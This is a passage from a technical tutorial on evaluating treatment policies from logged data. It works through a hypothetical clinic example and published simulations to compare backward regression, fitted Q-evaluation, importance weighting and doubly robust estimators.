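Analysts often check their models by simulating the "natural course", meaning the logging policy, and comparing the result with the recorded outcomes. In the Melbourne cohort study *Sustained adherence to a Mediterranean diet and physical activity on all-cause mortality*, simulated mortality was 9.88% and observed mortality 9.74%. A large mismatch is a clear warning, but a close match does not show that the models are accurate for other policies. In the clinic example, the wrong model gives 0.762 for the doctors' second-visit policy after a first treatment, exactly the recorded rate, because its errors cancel under the doctors'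 own mix of actions but not when the policy changes.

### Regressing backwards

The second method replaces each conditional average in Bellman's recursion with a regression. Epidemiologists call it iterated conditional expectation, or iterated regression. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Multi-Policy Causal Effect Estimation in Longitudinal Settings*, set it out as a loop over these steps:

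1. Regress the return on the last history and action.
2. For every recorded patient, replace the last action with the one that the candidate policy would take, and predict the return.
3. Regress those predictions on the history and action one decision earlier.
4. Replace the action again, predict again, and continue to the first decision. The average of the final predictions is the estimated value.

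In the clinic, the first regression gives the recovery rate for each combination of first treatment, illness and second treatment. The analyst then sets the second treatment to "treat" for everyone, so each well patient gets a prediction of 0.8 and each ill patient 0.6, whatever the doctor did and whether or not the patient recovered. The second regression averages these predictions by first treatment. The average is $(5{,}400\times0.8+3{,}600\times0.6)/9{,}000=0.72$ for the 9,000 patients treated at the first visit and 0.68 for the other 1,000. The policy treats everyone at the first visit, so the analyst sets the first treatment to "treat" for all 10,000 patients and gets an estimated recovery rate of 0.72.

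Step 2 can validly use states that arose under the doctors' first decisions. Chen and colleagues explain that each prediction is the expected outcome for a patient with that actual history if the policy takes over from there. The next regression averages those predictions separately for each earlier action, so the 60% of untreated patients who fell ill do not affect the estimate for treated patients.

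With a simple policy like this one, the backward method uses no random draws, so it has no simulation error. It also avoids modelling how states arise. If each state holds ten vital signs, the forward method needs their joint distribution at each visit, while the backward method needs only the average of one number. However, the backward method requires a new chain of regressions for every candidate policy, whereas the forward method can reuse one set of simulation models. Neither method protects against a wrong outcome model. The equal-effect model from the table gives 0.797 for "always treat" with either method.

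### Fitted Q-evaluation

Reinforcement learning researchers use the same backward method with a state in place of the full history, and call it fitted Q-evaluation. The log becomes a pile of single steps, each with a state $S_i$, an action $A_i$, a reward $R_i$ and a next state $S'_i$. Starting from any guess $\hat Q_0$, the program repeatedly solves a least-squares problem over some class $\mathcal F$ of functions:

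$$\hat Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\sum_i\Big(R_i+\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid S'_i)\,\hat Q_k(S'_i,a)-f(S_i,A_i)\Big)^2 .$$

The first two terms in the bracket, the immediate reward and the predicted value of what follows when the candidate policy acts, form the target. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 in the clinic. With a separate function for each decision, the full history as the state and $\gamma=1$, this is exactly iterated regression.

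A short state lets fitted Q-evaluation pool more data. In the clinic, recovery depends on illness and the second treatment but not directly on the first, so illness is an adequate state. Among patients who were well and received the second treatment, fitted Q-evaluation can therefore combine the 540 who had received the first treatment with the 40 who had not. When the same dynamics hold at every step, it can pool all steps and reuse one regression as often as necessary. Jiang and Xie show that $K$ rounds estimate the return from the first $K$ decisions, and discounting makes the remainder negligible for large $K$. All of this requires the state to include everything that matters for the future.

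### Errors that add up, and actions nobody logged

Each regression takes the previous one's predictions as its data, so errors travel back to the first decision. For a finite horizon without discounting, the error identity that Jiang and Xie use reads

$$\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\hat Q_t(S_t,A_t)-R_t-\hat V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $\hat V_{t+1}(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q_{t+1}(s,a)$ over the policy's actions, and is zero after the last decision. Every stage contributes its own regression error. If each of ten regressions is one point too high on average, the final estimate is ten points too high.

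This formula averages over the situations that the candidate policy would produce, but the regressions fit best in the situations most common in the log. Under "always treat", 60% of patients would be well at the second visit and get treatment there. In the log, 5.4% of patients had that history, so it is about 11 times as common under the candidate policy. The regressions' mean squared error can therefore be up to about 11 times as large under the candidate policy as in the log.

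When the log contains no example of an action, this ratio is infinite, but a regression still returns a number. In the earlier variation, the doctors always treat ill patients at the second visit, so the value of "treat first and never again" could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.94. The equal-effect model now estimates the treatment's effect only from well patients, whose chance of recovery it lowers by 10 points. The model therefore predicts that ill patients would have a 0.7 chance of recovery without treatment, 10 points higher than with it. The policy's estimated value becomes $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.7=0.82$, which is higher than that of any other policy, but its true value is 0.66. The output doesn't show that 0.28 of the estimate comes from ill patients left untreated at the second visit, of whom the log has no examples.

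Extrapolation of this kind is sometimes legitimate. Jiang and Xie show that with a linear model the log needs to cover only the directions in the model's inputs that the candidate policy uses, not every combination of state and action. The clinic's log meets that weaker condition, and 0.82 would be correct if the treatment affected everyone equally. We cannot check this assumption from the log, because nobody left an ill patient untreated. When the aim is to choose a policy, one response is to use pessimistic models, which lower their value estimates where the log has little data.

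### The g-null paradox

Some model errors are unavoidable with standard models. In the hypothetical HIV trial from the first section, the drug raised CD4 counts but had no effect on the final score, and hidden immune damage affected both the count and the score. The distribution of the CD4 count and the average score at each CD4 level both depend on the first treatment. The g-formula correctly gives no effect because these two dependencies cancel.

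Robins and Wasserman showed in 1997 that standard models usually cannot reproduce this cancellation. In McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021), in *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, the example has two treatment doses $a_1$ and $a_2$ and a state $s$ that is 0 or 1. The analyst uses a linear model for the outcome and a logistic one for the state:

$$\mathbb E[G\mid a_1,s,a_2]=\theta_0+\theta_1 s+\theta_2a_2+\theta_3a_1,\qquad P(S_2=1\mid a_1)=\frac{e^{\beta_0+\beta_1a_1}}{1+e^{\beta_0+\beta_1a_1}} .$$

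Putting both into the g-formula gives

$$\theta_0+\theta_2a_2+\theta_3a_1+\theta_1\,\frac{e^{\beta_0+\beta_1a_1}}{1+e^{\beta_0+\beta_1a_1}} .$$

If the treatment has no effect on the outcome, this quantity must be the same for every dose. A straight line in $a_1$ cannot cancel an S-shaped curve at every dose, so both must be flat, which requires $\theta_3=0$ and either $\theta_1=0$ or $\beta_1=0$. But $\theta_1=0$ contradicts the fact that the state predicts the outcome, and $\beta_1=0$ contradicts the fact that treatment changes the state. At least one of the two models must therefore be wrong whenever the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that this happens even in a sequentially randomised trial, and that the chance of finding an effect that isn't there goes to 1 as the trial grows.

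A *saturated* model, which has a separate parameter for every combination of inputs, avoids the problem but is impractical for continuous doses. With only two possible doses, the line can cancel the curve if the coefficients satisfy one exact equation. McGrath and colleagues also show that the same contradiction arises when the second dose works and the first does not, so finding an effect is not a good enough reason to dismiss the paradox.

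To measure the resulting bias, McGrath and colleagues simulated 250 datasets of 10,000 people for each scenario. The outcome averaged 500 with a standard deviation of about 100, and the treatment had no effect. They estimated the difference in outcome between a high and a low continuous dose, using models that included past states in increasing detail. As a benchmark, they also ran an analysis that used the hidden cause, which would be impossible with real data.

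| Model of past states | Bias, 1 time point | Bias, 5 | Bias, 10 | 95% intervals containing the truth, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 18.2 | 48.7 | 50.4 | 0% |
| Average plus two latest values | 0.6 | 19.6 | 34.4 | 7% |
| Every past value separately | 0.6 | −5.5 | −13.5 | 73% |
| Hidden cause known | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 94% |

A bias of 50 is half a standard deviation, enough to make a useless drug look strongly effective. With a yes-or-no treatment, the most detailed model had a much smaller bias, −1.1 at ten time points. Two earlier simulation studies also found less cause for concern. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) found no excess of false positives, though in smaller samples, and a 2017 comparison by Eleanor Murray and co-authors found negligible bias. The paradox guarantees some error, but the size of that error depends on the horizon and on how crudely the models represent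 the past.

### Letting a neural network model the history

One could instead use machine learning models that do not fix the shape of these relationships in advance. McGrath and colleagues left them out in 2021 because earlier simulations had suggested that using such models in this kind of formula could do worse than ordinary regression. Li, Rein and colleagues (2026), including McGrath and Hernán, later tested the idea in *A plug-in estimator of the non-iterative conditional expectation g-formula*. They replaced the parametric models in a forward simulation with LSTMs, neural networks that read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary of it. One network generates the next month's measurements and another predicts the outcome.

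They simulated people with HIV over ten months, with a class of HIV drugs as the treatment and cardiovascular events as the outcome. In the harder scenario, each month depended on the person's entire history. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people and 1,000 datasets of 10,000, and took the true risks from a simulation of 10 million people. Each estimate used 10,000 artificial patients and 300 bootstrap samples. Under "never treat", where the true risk was 21.29%, the results were:

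| Estimator | Bias in points, 1,000 people | Bias, 10,000 people | Intervals containing the truth, 1,000 | Same, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple parametric models | −10.12 | −10.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Richer parametric models | −4.39 | −4.25 | 21% | 0% |
| LSTM, tuned on separate data | 1.44 | −0.21 | 86% | 94% |

This is almost entirely model error. With ten times as many people, the variance of the richer parametric estimate fell to about a tenth, but its bias hardly changed. The intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so the share that contained the truth fell from 21% to zero. Always treating instead of never treating lowers the true risk by 8.5 points. With 10,000 people, the simple models estimated a reduction of 1.2 points and the richer ones 4.3, while the LSTM came within 0.1 points of the truth. A natural-course check would have revealed the error in the simple models, which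 estimated a risk of 10.6% when the true risk was 16.8%.

The LSTM's advantage was smaller in the easier scenario, where only the previous month mattered. With 10,000 people, its bias for "never treat" was −0.63 points, compared with 0.99 for the richer parametric models. The LSTM also takes hours to run, while the parametric version takes minutes, and there is not yet a theorem explaining why its intervals are about right. So an analyst with 1,000 patients and a plausible simple model may not gain much from the LSTM, but one with 10,000 patients and a long history probably should not rely on simple regressions alone.

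### Bellman completeness

In ordinary regression, an analyst with enough data will find the true function if the chosen class of functions contains it, a condition called *realizability*. Fitted Q-evaluation can fail even when realizability holds. The standard example has two states and one parameter, and goes back to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in 1996.

There is only one action and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The analyst assumes a value of $\theta$ for state 1 and $2\theta$ for state 2, which is exactly right when $\theta=0$. Suppose the log contains equal numbers of steps from each state and the current guess is $\theta$. The next state is always state 2, so the target is $2\gamma\theta$ in both cases, and the regression chooses the $\theta'$ that minimises

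$$(\theta'-2\gamma\theta)^2+(2\theta'-2\gamma\theta)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta'=1.2\,\gamma\,\theta .$$

With $\gamma=0.95$, each round multiplies the error by 1.14, so fifty rounds multiply it by about 700. Jiang and Xie stress that this happens even with unlimited data and exact minimisation.

The targets are the same for both states, but the only function in the class with equal values at both states is zero. The regression therefore can't fit the targets exactly, and its error carries into the next round's targets. The usual remedy is to assume *Bellman completeness*. Let $\mathcal T^\pi f$ be the function that gives the expected target when $f$ supplies the predictions. The class is complete if $\mathcal T^\pi f$ belongs to $\mathcal F$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$, so that the class can represent the expected targets exactly in every regression in the sequence.

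Completeness is an awkward assumption because enlarging a function class can break it. In the example, the class containing only the zero function is complete. Adding all the other values of $\theta$ breaks completeness, and adding every remaining function of the two states restores it. An analyst worried about a poor fit therefore cannot simply choose a richer model. Completeness holds for the clinic because its tables can represent any function of state and action. It also holds in a *linear MDP*, a decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

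Even a cleverer method needs some extra assumptions. Foster and co-authors proved in 2021 that, in the worst case, realizability and good coverage are not enough for reliable evaluation from a reasonable amount of data.

### Ways around completeness

Instead of iterating, one can search directly for a function that agrees with its own targets. The obvious loss is the squared gap between $f(S_i,A_i)$ and the target built from $f$. But each target uses one random next state, so the loss also includes the variance of the target. Because that variance depends on $f$, minimising the loss favours functions that vary little across next states, whether or not they are correct. Two independent next states from the same state and action would fix this, but only a simulator can supply them. Antos and co-authors (2008) instead estimate the variance with a second regression and subtract it. However, the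 function class for the second regression must contain the targets, and if the analyst uses the same class for both regressions, this requirement is again Bellman completeness.

Fitted Q-evaluation needs only single steps, but most logs record whole trajectories, which another approach uses. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) gives an evaluation method that does this with a manageable number of samples. The method assumes that the Q-values are linear in known features and that coverage is good, but it does not require the function class to be complete.

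van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, keep the ordinary regressions and change only how much each recorded step counts. They trace the instability to a mismatch. The regression measures error by how often situations occur in the log, but Bellman's recursion is only sure to shrink errors measured by how often the candidate policy would visit them. So they weight each step by the ratio of the two frequencies, counting later visits less by a discount $\beta$. Each round then multiplies the error by at most $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$, which is below 1 as long as $\beta$ lies between $\gamma^2$ and 1.

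In the two-state example with $\beta=\gamma=0.95$, the policy makes 2.5% of its discounted visits to state 1 and 97.5% to state 2. The weighted regression gives $\theta'\approx0.956\,\theta$, so the error now decays to zero.

If the true Q-values are not in the class, the final error can be up to $1/(1-\gamma/\sqrt\beta)$ times that of the best function in the class, or about 40 times in this example. The theorem covers only convex classes of functions, which excludes standard neural networks of fixed size. The analyst also has to estimate the weights, which in earlier methods often reintroduced a completeness assumption.

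van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, address that last point. Their method estimates the weights by its own sequence of fits, and measures error by relative entropy, a distance between probability distributions that the recursion for the weights always shrinks. It needs the true weights to be in the class, but the class need not be complete. Combined with the weighted regressions, it gives consistent estimates if one class contains the Q-values and another contains the weights.

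Both methods need the log to cover what the candidate policy does. When it doesn't, the 2026 paper offers a variant that counts only the rewards the policy would collect before it first reaches a situation the log doesn't cover. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value. In the clinic whose doctors always treat the ill, the bound for "treat first and never again" would be 0.54, the contribution of the well patients, compared with 0.82 from the equal-effect regression. The lower bound seems more useful to a hospital deciding whether to try the policy.

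### Comparing several policies

Hospitals usually want to compare a handful of similar policies, and the difference between two estimates can be much less accurate than either one. Chen and colleagues point out that the standard practice is to train a separate set of networks for each policy. The random errors in the two sets of networks do not cancel, so the estimated difference is generally not zero even if the policies are identical.

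In backward regression, the Q-values at decision $t$ depend only on what the policy does after $t$, so two policies that agree from then on have the same Q-values there. The program PEQ-Net uses this fact to train one network for all the policies, with a description of the remaining part of each policy as an extra input. The descriptions come from applying every policy to the recorded histories and measuring how differently the policies act. A final correction uses a model of the logging policy.

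Chen and colleagues compared PEQ-Net with DeepLTMLE, which has the same network design but treats each policy separately. They ran twenty repetitions using 1,000 intensive-care records with fifteen time steps. The measurements were partly real, but the treatments and outcomes were synthetic so that the true differences between policies were known. For two policies that differed at every step, the root-mean-square error in the estimated difference fell from 0.37 with DeepLTMLE to 0.14 with PEQ-Net in the setting with more feedback between treatment and condition. For policies that differed only in the first two steps, the error fell from 0.13 to 0.0003. Much of this advantage remained without the final correction, so it comes mainly from the regressions.

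Both methods were less accurate for extreme policies. In comparisons of a moderate policy with always treating and with never treating, the errors were 1.8 and 2.5 for DeepLTMLE and about 0.7 at best for PEQ-Net. The theory behind PEQ-Net assumes that a small change in policy has a small effect on outcomes. This is plausible for most dosing thresholds but would fail if patients deteriorated sharply beyond some point.

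Chen and colleagues also applied the method to 999 real sepsis patients on drugs that raise blood pressure. They compared four rules, which stopped the drugs once blood pressure had stayed above 65, 70, 75 or 80 mmHg for twelve hours. Higher targets were associated with slightly higher lactate at 72 hours, a sign of poor blood supply to the tissues. This is consistent with a randomised trial that had found no survival benefit from higher targets, although the trial measured a different outcome.

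## Monte Carlo estimates from reweighted logs

The methods in the last section need a model of how patients respond to treatment, and if the model is wrong, the estimated value will be wrong however long the log is. A logged-return estimate reweights the recorded returns instead, so it doesn't need this model, but the analyst must know or estimate how likely the logging policy was to take each action.

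### The weighted average

Write $\rho_t=\pi(A_t\mid h_t)/\mu(A_t\mid h_t)$ for the ratio of action probabilities at decision $t$, and $W_t=\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t$ for the product so far. The full product $W_H$ is the importance weight $W$ from the second section. With $n$ trajectories, the plain weighted estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{plain}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W^{(i)}G^{(i)} .$$

As that section showed, $\mathbb E_\mu[WG]=V(\pi)$. Each term in the average has this mean, so the average is an unbiased estimate of $V(\pi)$, even when $n=1$.

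An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. The estimate for "always treat" from one clinic patient is 11.1 if she was well, got both treatments and recovered (probability 0.0432). It is 1.23 if she was ill, got both treatments and recovered (probability 0.1944), and 0 otherwise. The estimate's mean is 0.72, which is the correct value, but no single patient gives an estimate near that.

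### Leaving out later ratios

If rewards arrive along the way, the plain estimate multiplies an early reward by ratios for decisions that came after it. These ratios cannot affect the reward and only add noise. The per-decision estimate drops them:

$$\hat V_{\text{per-decision}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^H W_t^{(i)}R_t^{(i)} .$$

Replacing $W R_t$ with $W_tR_t$ keeps the estimate unbiased. Given the history, each ratio has mean $\sum_a\mu(a\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h)/\mu(a\mid h)=1$, so averaging over the later decisions turns $W R_t$ into $W_tR_t$.

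In the clinic example, the only reward comes at the end, so the two estimates are identical. If patients also earned one point for being well at the second visit, that point's contribution for "always treat" would have a variance of 0.31 per patient with the first ratio alone and 6.31 with both.

The per-decision estimate can be worse than the plain one. For example, if a reward of 1 at the first decision is always followed by −1 at the second, every return is zero and the plain estimate is always exactly right. The per-decision estimate weights the two rewards differently, so they no longer cancel. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, give a two-step example without negative rewards in which the variance is 0.12 for plain weighting and 0.24 for per-decision weighting. They prove that per-decision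 weighting cannot be worse if trajectories with large weights also tend to have large weighted rewards, and they expect this to hold when the candidate policy is close to optimal.

### Dividing by the total weight

The weights average one in expectation, but in a particular log they may not. The self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\text{self}}=\frac{\sum_i W^{(i)}G^{(i)}}{\sum_i W^{(i)}} .$$

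In a log of 1,000 clinic patients, an average of 54 are well at the second visit after receiving the first treatment and then receive the second. Each has a weight of 11.1 under "always treat". Suppose that by luck there are 60, of whom 48 recover, the expected 80%, and that the patients who were ill at the second visit contribute their expected weight of 400 and 240 weighted recoveries. The plain estimate is then 0.773, because the six extra patients are weighted as 67 people. The total weight is 1,067, so the self-normalised estimate is 0.725, much closer to the true 0.72. The self-normalised estimate also always lies between zero and one, whereas the plain estimate can exceed one.

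Normalizing the weights biases the estimate in small samples. With a single trajectory the weight cancels, and the estimate is that patient's return. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) points out that the mean of a related estimator then equals the logging policy's value, and moves towards the candidate's value as the log grows. When some weights are zero, as in the clinic, the mean starts instead from the unweighted average return of matching patients, which is 0.63 for "always treat". With 1,000 patients the bias is about −0.0005, much smaller than the standard error.

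*A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet, 2017) compares such estimates for a single decision. Part of the error comes from which actions the log contains, and part from noise in the rewards. If the rewards have no noise, the best estimate averages the logged rewards for each action and weights those averages by the candidate policy's action probabilities, which amounts to a simple fitted model. If the noise is large, plain weighting is close to optimal because it gives little influence to actions logged only once or twice. Self-normalised weighting lies between the two.

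Nedelec and colleagues also consider logs from several logging policies. Suppose two doctors see equal numbers of well patients, and one treats them with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.19. If the weights use each doctor's own probability, a patient treated by the first doctor gets a factor of 100. If they use the average probability, 0.1, every treated patient gets a factor of 10. Both estimates are unbiased, and Nedelec and colleagues prove that using the average never gives a larger variance.

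### Effective sample size in the clinic

If every return had the same noise, a weighted average would be as precise as an unweighted average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i W^{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(W^{(i)}\big)^2}\;\approx\;\frac{n}{1+\operatorname{Var}(W)}$$

trajectories. This is the effective sample size. The table shows it for 1,000 clinic patients, with the standard error of each estimate in percentage points of recovery.

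| Candidate policy | Value | Patients who match | Effective sample size | Plain | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat first, then only the ill | 0.78 | 810 | 810 | 1.88 | 1.46 |
| Treat first and never again | 0.66 | 522 | 193 | 3.96 | 4.02 |
| Always treat | 0.72 | 378 | 140 | 7.15 | 3.51 |

All 810 patients who match the best rule have the same weight, $1/0.81$, so weighting them loses no information. For "always treat", 378 patients followed the policy, but the 54 well patients have 60% of the weight and the 324 ill ones have 40%, so the estimate depends mostly on the 54.

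Self-normalising halves the error for "always treat" but does not reduce it for "treat first and never again". The patients with large weights under the second policy are the 36 who were ill and went untreated. Most of them did not recover, so they add zeros to the plain sum, and their large weights contribute little to its error. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, not on who recovered. It implies a standard error of 3.4 points for this policy, but the actual figure is about 4.0. It is still a quick way to see how little of a log is relevant to a candidate policy.

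### Why long horizons break the weights

The second moment of the weight determines the effective sample size, and it grows by multiplication. Given the history, the expected square of one ratio is

$$\mathbb E_\mu[\rho_t^2\mid h_t]=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid h_t)^2}{\mu(a\mid h_t)}\;\ge\;1,$$

and it equals one only if the two policies agree there. Each further decision multiplies the second moment by an average of such factors. If the factor is 1.4 at each decision, ten decisions multiply the second moment by 29 and fifty by about 20 million.

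Jiang and Xie turn this into an error bound. Let $C$ be the largest ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\mu(a\mid s)$ for any state and action, so that no weight exceeds $C^H$. A non-negative weight with mean one has a second moment no larger than its maximum, so $\mathbb E[W^2]\le C^H$. If returns lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor,

$$|\hat V_{\text{plain}}-V(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C^H}{n}\log\frac1\delta}.$$

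To keep the same guarantee, the log must grow by a factor of $C$ with each added decision, a problem called the *curse of horizon*. For "always treat", $C$ is 10, so the bound is 100, while the true second moment is 7.2. Although the bound is loose, Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of plain weighting grows at least exponentially with the horizon. The main exception is a candidate so close to the logging policy that $C$ is about $1+1/H$, which keeps $C^H$ bounded.

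*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates the variance exactly for a simulated home-visiting programme. Each family's functioning is at one of five levels, and each period a counsellor either makes an extra visit or doesn't. The logging policy makes the visit with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, higher for families in greater need. The candidate policy makes it with probability 0.9 for the two neediest groups and 0.1 for the others. The last column shows how many trajectories are needed for an effective sample size of 100.

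| Horizon | Variance of the weight | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 380 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 1,540 |
| 16 | 256 | 25,700 |
| 32 | 73,000 | 7.3 million |
| 64 | 5.8 billion | 580 billion |

The variance grows by a factor of about 1.43 per decision, although neither policy does anything extreme.

### Why a sample does not reveal the variance

The survey also estimated these variances from 100,000 simulated trajectories. The estimate for horizon 64 was lower than the one for horizon 32, although the true variance is about 80,000 times larger.

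The weights have mean one, but a typical weight is close to zero. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate chooses one of them with probability 0.75. Each ratio is then 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. A 100-step trajectory with fifty of each has a weight of $1.5^{50} \times 0.5^{50} = 0.75^{50}$, or about 0.0000006. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the weight shrinks to zero exponentially fast with probability one as the trajectory gets longer. The mean stays at one because a few very rare trajectories have enormous weights. If a log happens to include none of them, all its weights are small, and so is their sample variance.

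In another example from the survey, the logging policy tosses a coin each period to decide whether to replace an engine. The candidate keeps engines with low mileage and replaces those with high mileage, so every ratio is 2 or 0. In a log of twelve trajectories with four periods, only one trajectory matches the candidate in every period. It has a weight of 16 and a return of 2.22, so the plain estimate is $16\times2.22/12\approx2.97$ and the self-normalised estimate is 2.22. The exact value is 2.05. With ten periods, 21 of 40 simulated logs contain no fully matching trajectory. In those logs the total weight is zero, so the self-normalised estimate is undefined, and the plain estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero.

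With such a log, an analyst who relies on the standard error would report a value of exactly zero. The average weight is a better warning sign, because it should be near one and here it is zero. But at long horizons an average weight near one gives limited reassurance, because one moderately rare trajectory can bring it there by chance.

Some of this difficulty is unnecessary. Jiang and Xie note that in the coin-toss problem with only one state, a modest log would show the average reward of each action, which is all the analyst needs. Weighting still requires whole sequences of actions to match.

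### Adding a model to the weights

A fitted model has little variance but may be biased, and weighting has no bias but may have enormous variance. The doubly robust estimator combines them. With one decision, state $S$, action $A$ and reward $R$, it is

$$\hat V(S)+\rho\,\big(R-\hat Q(S,A)\big),\qquad \hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a).$$

The first term is the model's prediction of the candidate's value. The second is the model's error for the action the logging policy took, weighted to represent the candidate's actions. If the model is good, its errors are small, so multiplying them by a large weight distorts the estimate less than multiplying the whole reward would.

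Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to many decisions. They noticed that we can write the per-decision estimate as a recursion, $\rho_t(R_t+\text{estimate from }t+1)$. Each decision then looks like a one-decision problem whose reward is $R_t$ plus the estimate of everything that follows. Applying the one-decision formula at every step gives

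$$\hat V^{DR}_t=\hat V_t(h_t)+\rho_t\Big(R_t+\hat V^{DR}_{t+1}-\hat Q_t(h_t,A_t)\Big),\qquad \hat V^{DR}_{H+1}=0,$$

and substituting each line into the one before it gives

$$\hat V^{DR}_1=\hat V_1(h_1)+\sum_{t=1}^H W_t\Big(R_t+\hat V_{t+1}(h_{t+1})-\hat Q_t(h_t,A_t)\Big).$$

The estimate is the average of this score over all trajectories. The bracket is the same quantity as in the last section's error formula for backward regression, but with the opposite sign, so the weighted sum estimates the regression's total error and removes it.

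The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the Q-values are correct, but it can be biased if both are wrong. Correct Q-values are enough because each bracket then averages zero given the history and action, whatever the weights are. Setting $\hat Q=0$ gives the per-decision estimate.

The equal-effect model from the last section shows how the correction works. Its estimate for "always treat" is 0.797, because it predicts recovery rates of 0.944 for well treated patients and 0.576 for ill ones, but the true rates are 0.8 and 0.6. After weighting, 60% of patients are well and 40% ill, so the average error is $0.6\times(-0.144)+0.4\times0.024=-0.077$. Adding this to 0.797 gives 0.72. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is 3.6 points with this wrong model, about half that of plain weighting, and 3.5 with correct Q-values.

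Suppose the analyst avoids weights of 11.1 by treating every logging probability below 0.2 as 0.2. This is a common form of *clipping*, and it halves the weight of well patients who got the second treatment. Plain weighting then averages 0.48 for "always treat", a bias of 24 points, while its standard error falls from 7.1 to 3.7 points. The doubly robust estimate with correct Q-values still averages 0.72. With the equal-effect model it averages 0.763, because only half of the model's error for well patients gets corrected. The remaining error of 0.043 is the model's error of 0.144, times the half left uncorrected, times the 60% of patients affected.

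### What no model can remove

Jiang and Li's variance formula splits the variance into parts that come from the logged actions, the states that follow and the rewards. Better Q-values reduce only the part that comes from the actions. The noise in states and rewards remains, multiplied by the squared weights. For "always treat", the variance per patient is 5.11 with plain weighting and 1.20 with perfect Q-values. Almost all of the 1.20 comes from chance in whether the rare, heavily weighted patients recovered.

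If the analyst assumes nothing about the process except that states and actions are discrete, Jiang and Li prove that the doubly robust estimator with perfect Q-values reaches the lowest variance that any unbiased estimator can have. Uehara and colleagues give the general form of this limit for processes that may depend on the whole history:

$$\frac1n\Big(\operatorname{Var}[V_1(h_1)]+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\mu\big[W_t^2\,\operatorname{Var}(R_t+V_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,A_t)\big]\Big).$$

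The limit generally grows exponentially with the horizon because $W_t^2$ is inside the sum. A better reweighting formula therefore can't remove the curse of horizon without an additional assumption about the process. For example, assuming a Markov state lets the analyst replace the products $W_t$ with ratios of how often each policy visits a state.

Thomas and Brunskill accept a little bias to reduce the variance. Their weighted doubly robust estimator uses self-normalised weights in the correction. A second estimator, MAGIC, applies the weighted correction to the early part of each trajectory and relies on the model for the rest. It mixes the estimates from several switching points in proportions chosen to minimise the estimated mean squared error.

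### Errors in a simulation

The survey compared these estimators on the simulated home-visiting programme, repeating each experiment 500 times. The fitted model is a table of transition and reward frequencies, which is the correct form for this simulation. The first column of errors is for horizon 16 with 2,000 trajectories. The second column is for horizon 64 with 500 trajectories and gives errors relative to the true value.

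| Estimator | Error, horizon 16 | Relative error, horizon 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 1.24 |
| Self-normalised, per decision | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Per-decision | 0.60 | 2.06 |
| Plain weighting | 1.56 | 2.85 |

At horizon 16, the fitted model is much more accurate than the reweighted estimate, as the theory suggests. Reweighting leaves an effective sample size of only about 8 out of 2,000, and the fitted model also benefits from having the right form.

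The last column needs more caution. With a weight variance of 5.8 billion, an average over 500 weights has a standard deviation of about 3,400, so the true relative error of plain weighting must be in the thousands. The simulated error is only 2.85 because the 250,000 trajectories at that horizon almost certainly missed the rare ones with very large weights. The per-decision and doubly robust figures probably have the same problem. The self-normalised error looks modest for a different reason. When a few trajectories hold nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to their actual rewards, which are of a plausible size.

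In a second experiment the survey deliberately used wrong Q-values, wrong logging probabilities or both, with 500 trajectories and horizon 16:

| Estimator | Q-values | Logging probabilities | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | Right | Right | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Right | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | Right | Wrong | 0.08 | 6.42 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Wrong | 1.71 | 7.86 |
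| Per-decision | Not used | Wrong | 79.1 | 86.7 |
| Fitted model | Wrong | Not used | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Consistent with the theorem, the doubly robust estimator's bias was indistinguishable from zero when one of its two parts was wrong, while the per-decision estimate with the same wrong logging probabilities was off by 79. But the theorem is about the average over many logs, and the estimate from any one log can be far off. When the logging probabilities were wrong, the typical error was 6.42, more than eight times as large as when they were right. An analyst has only one log, so being right on average is of little use when the typical error is that large.

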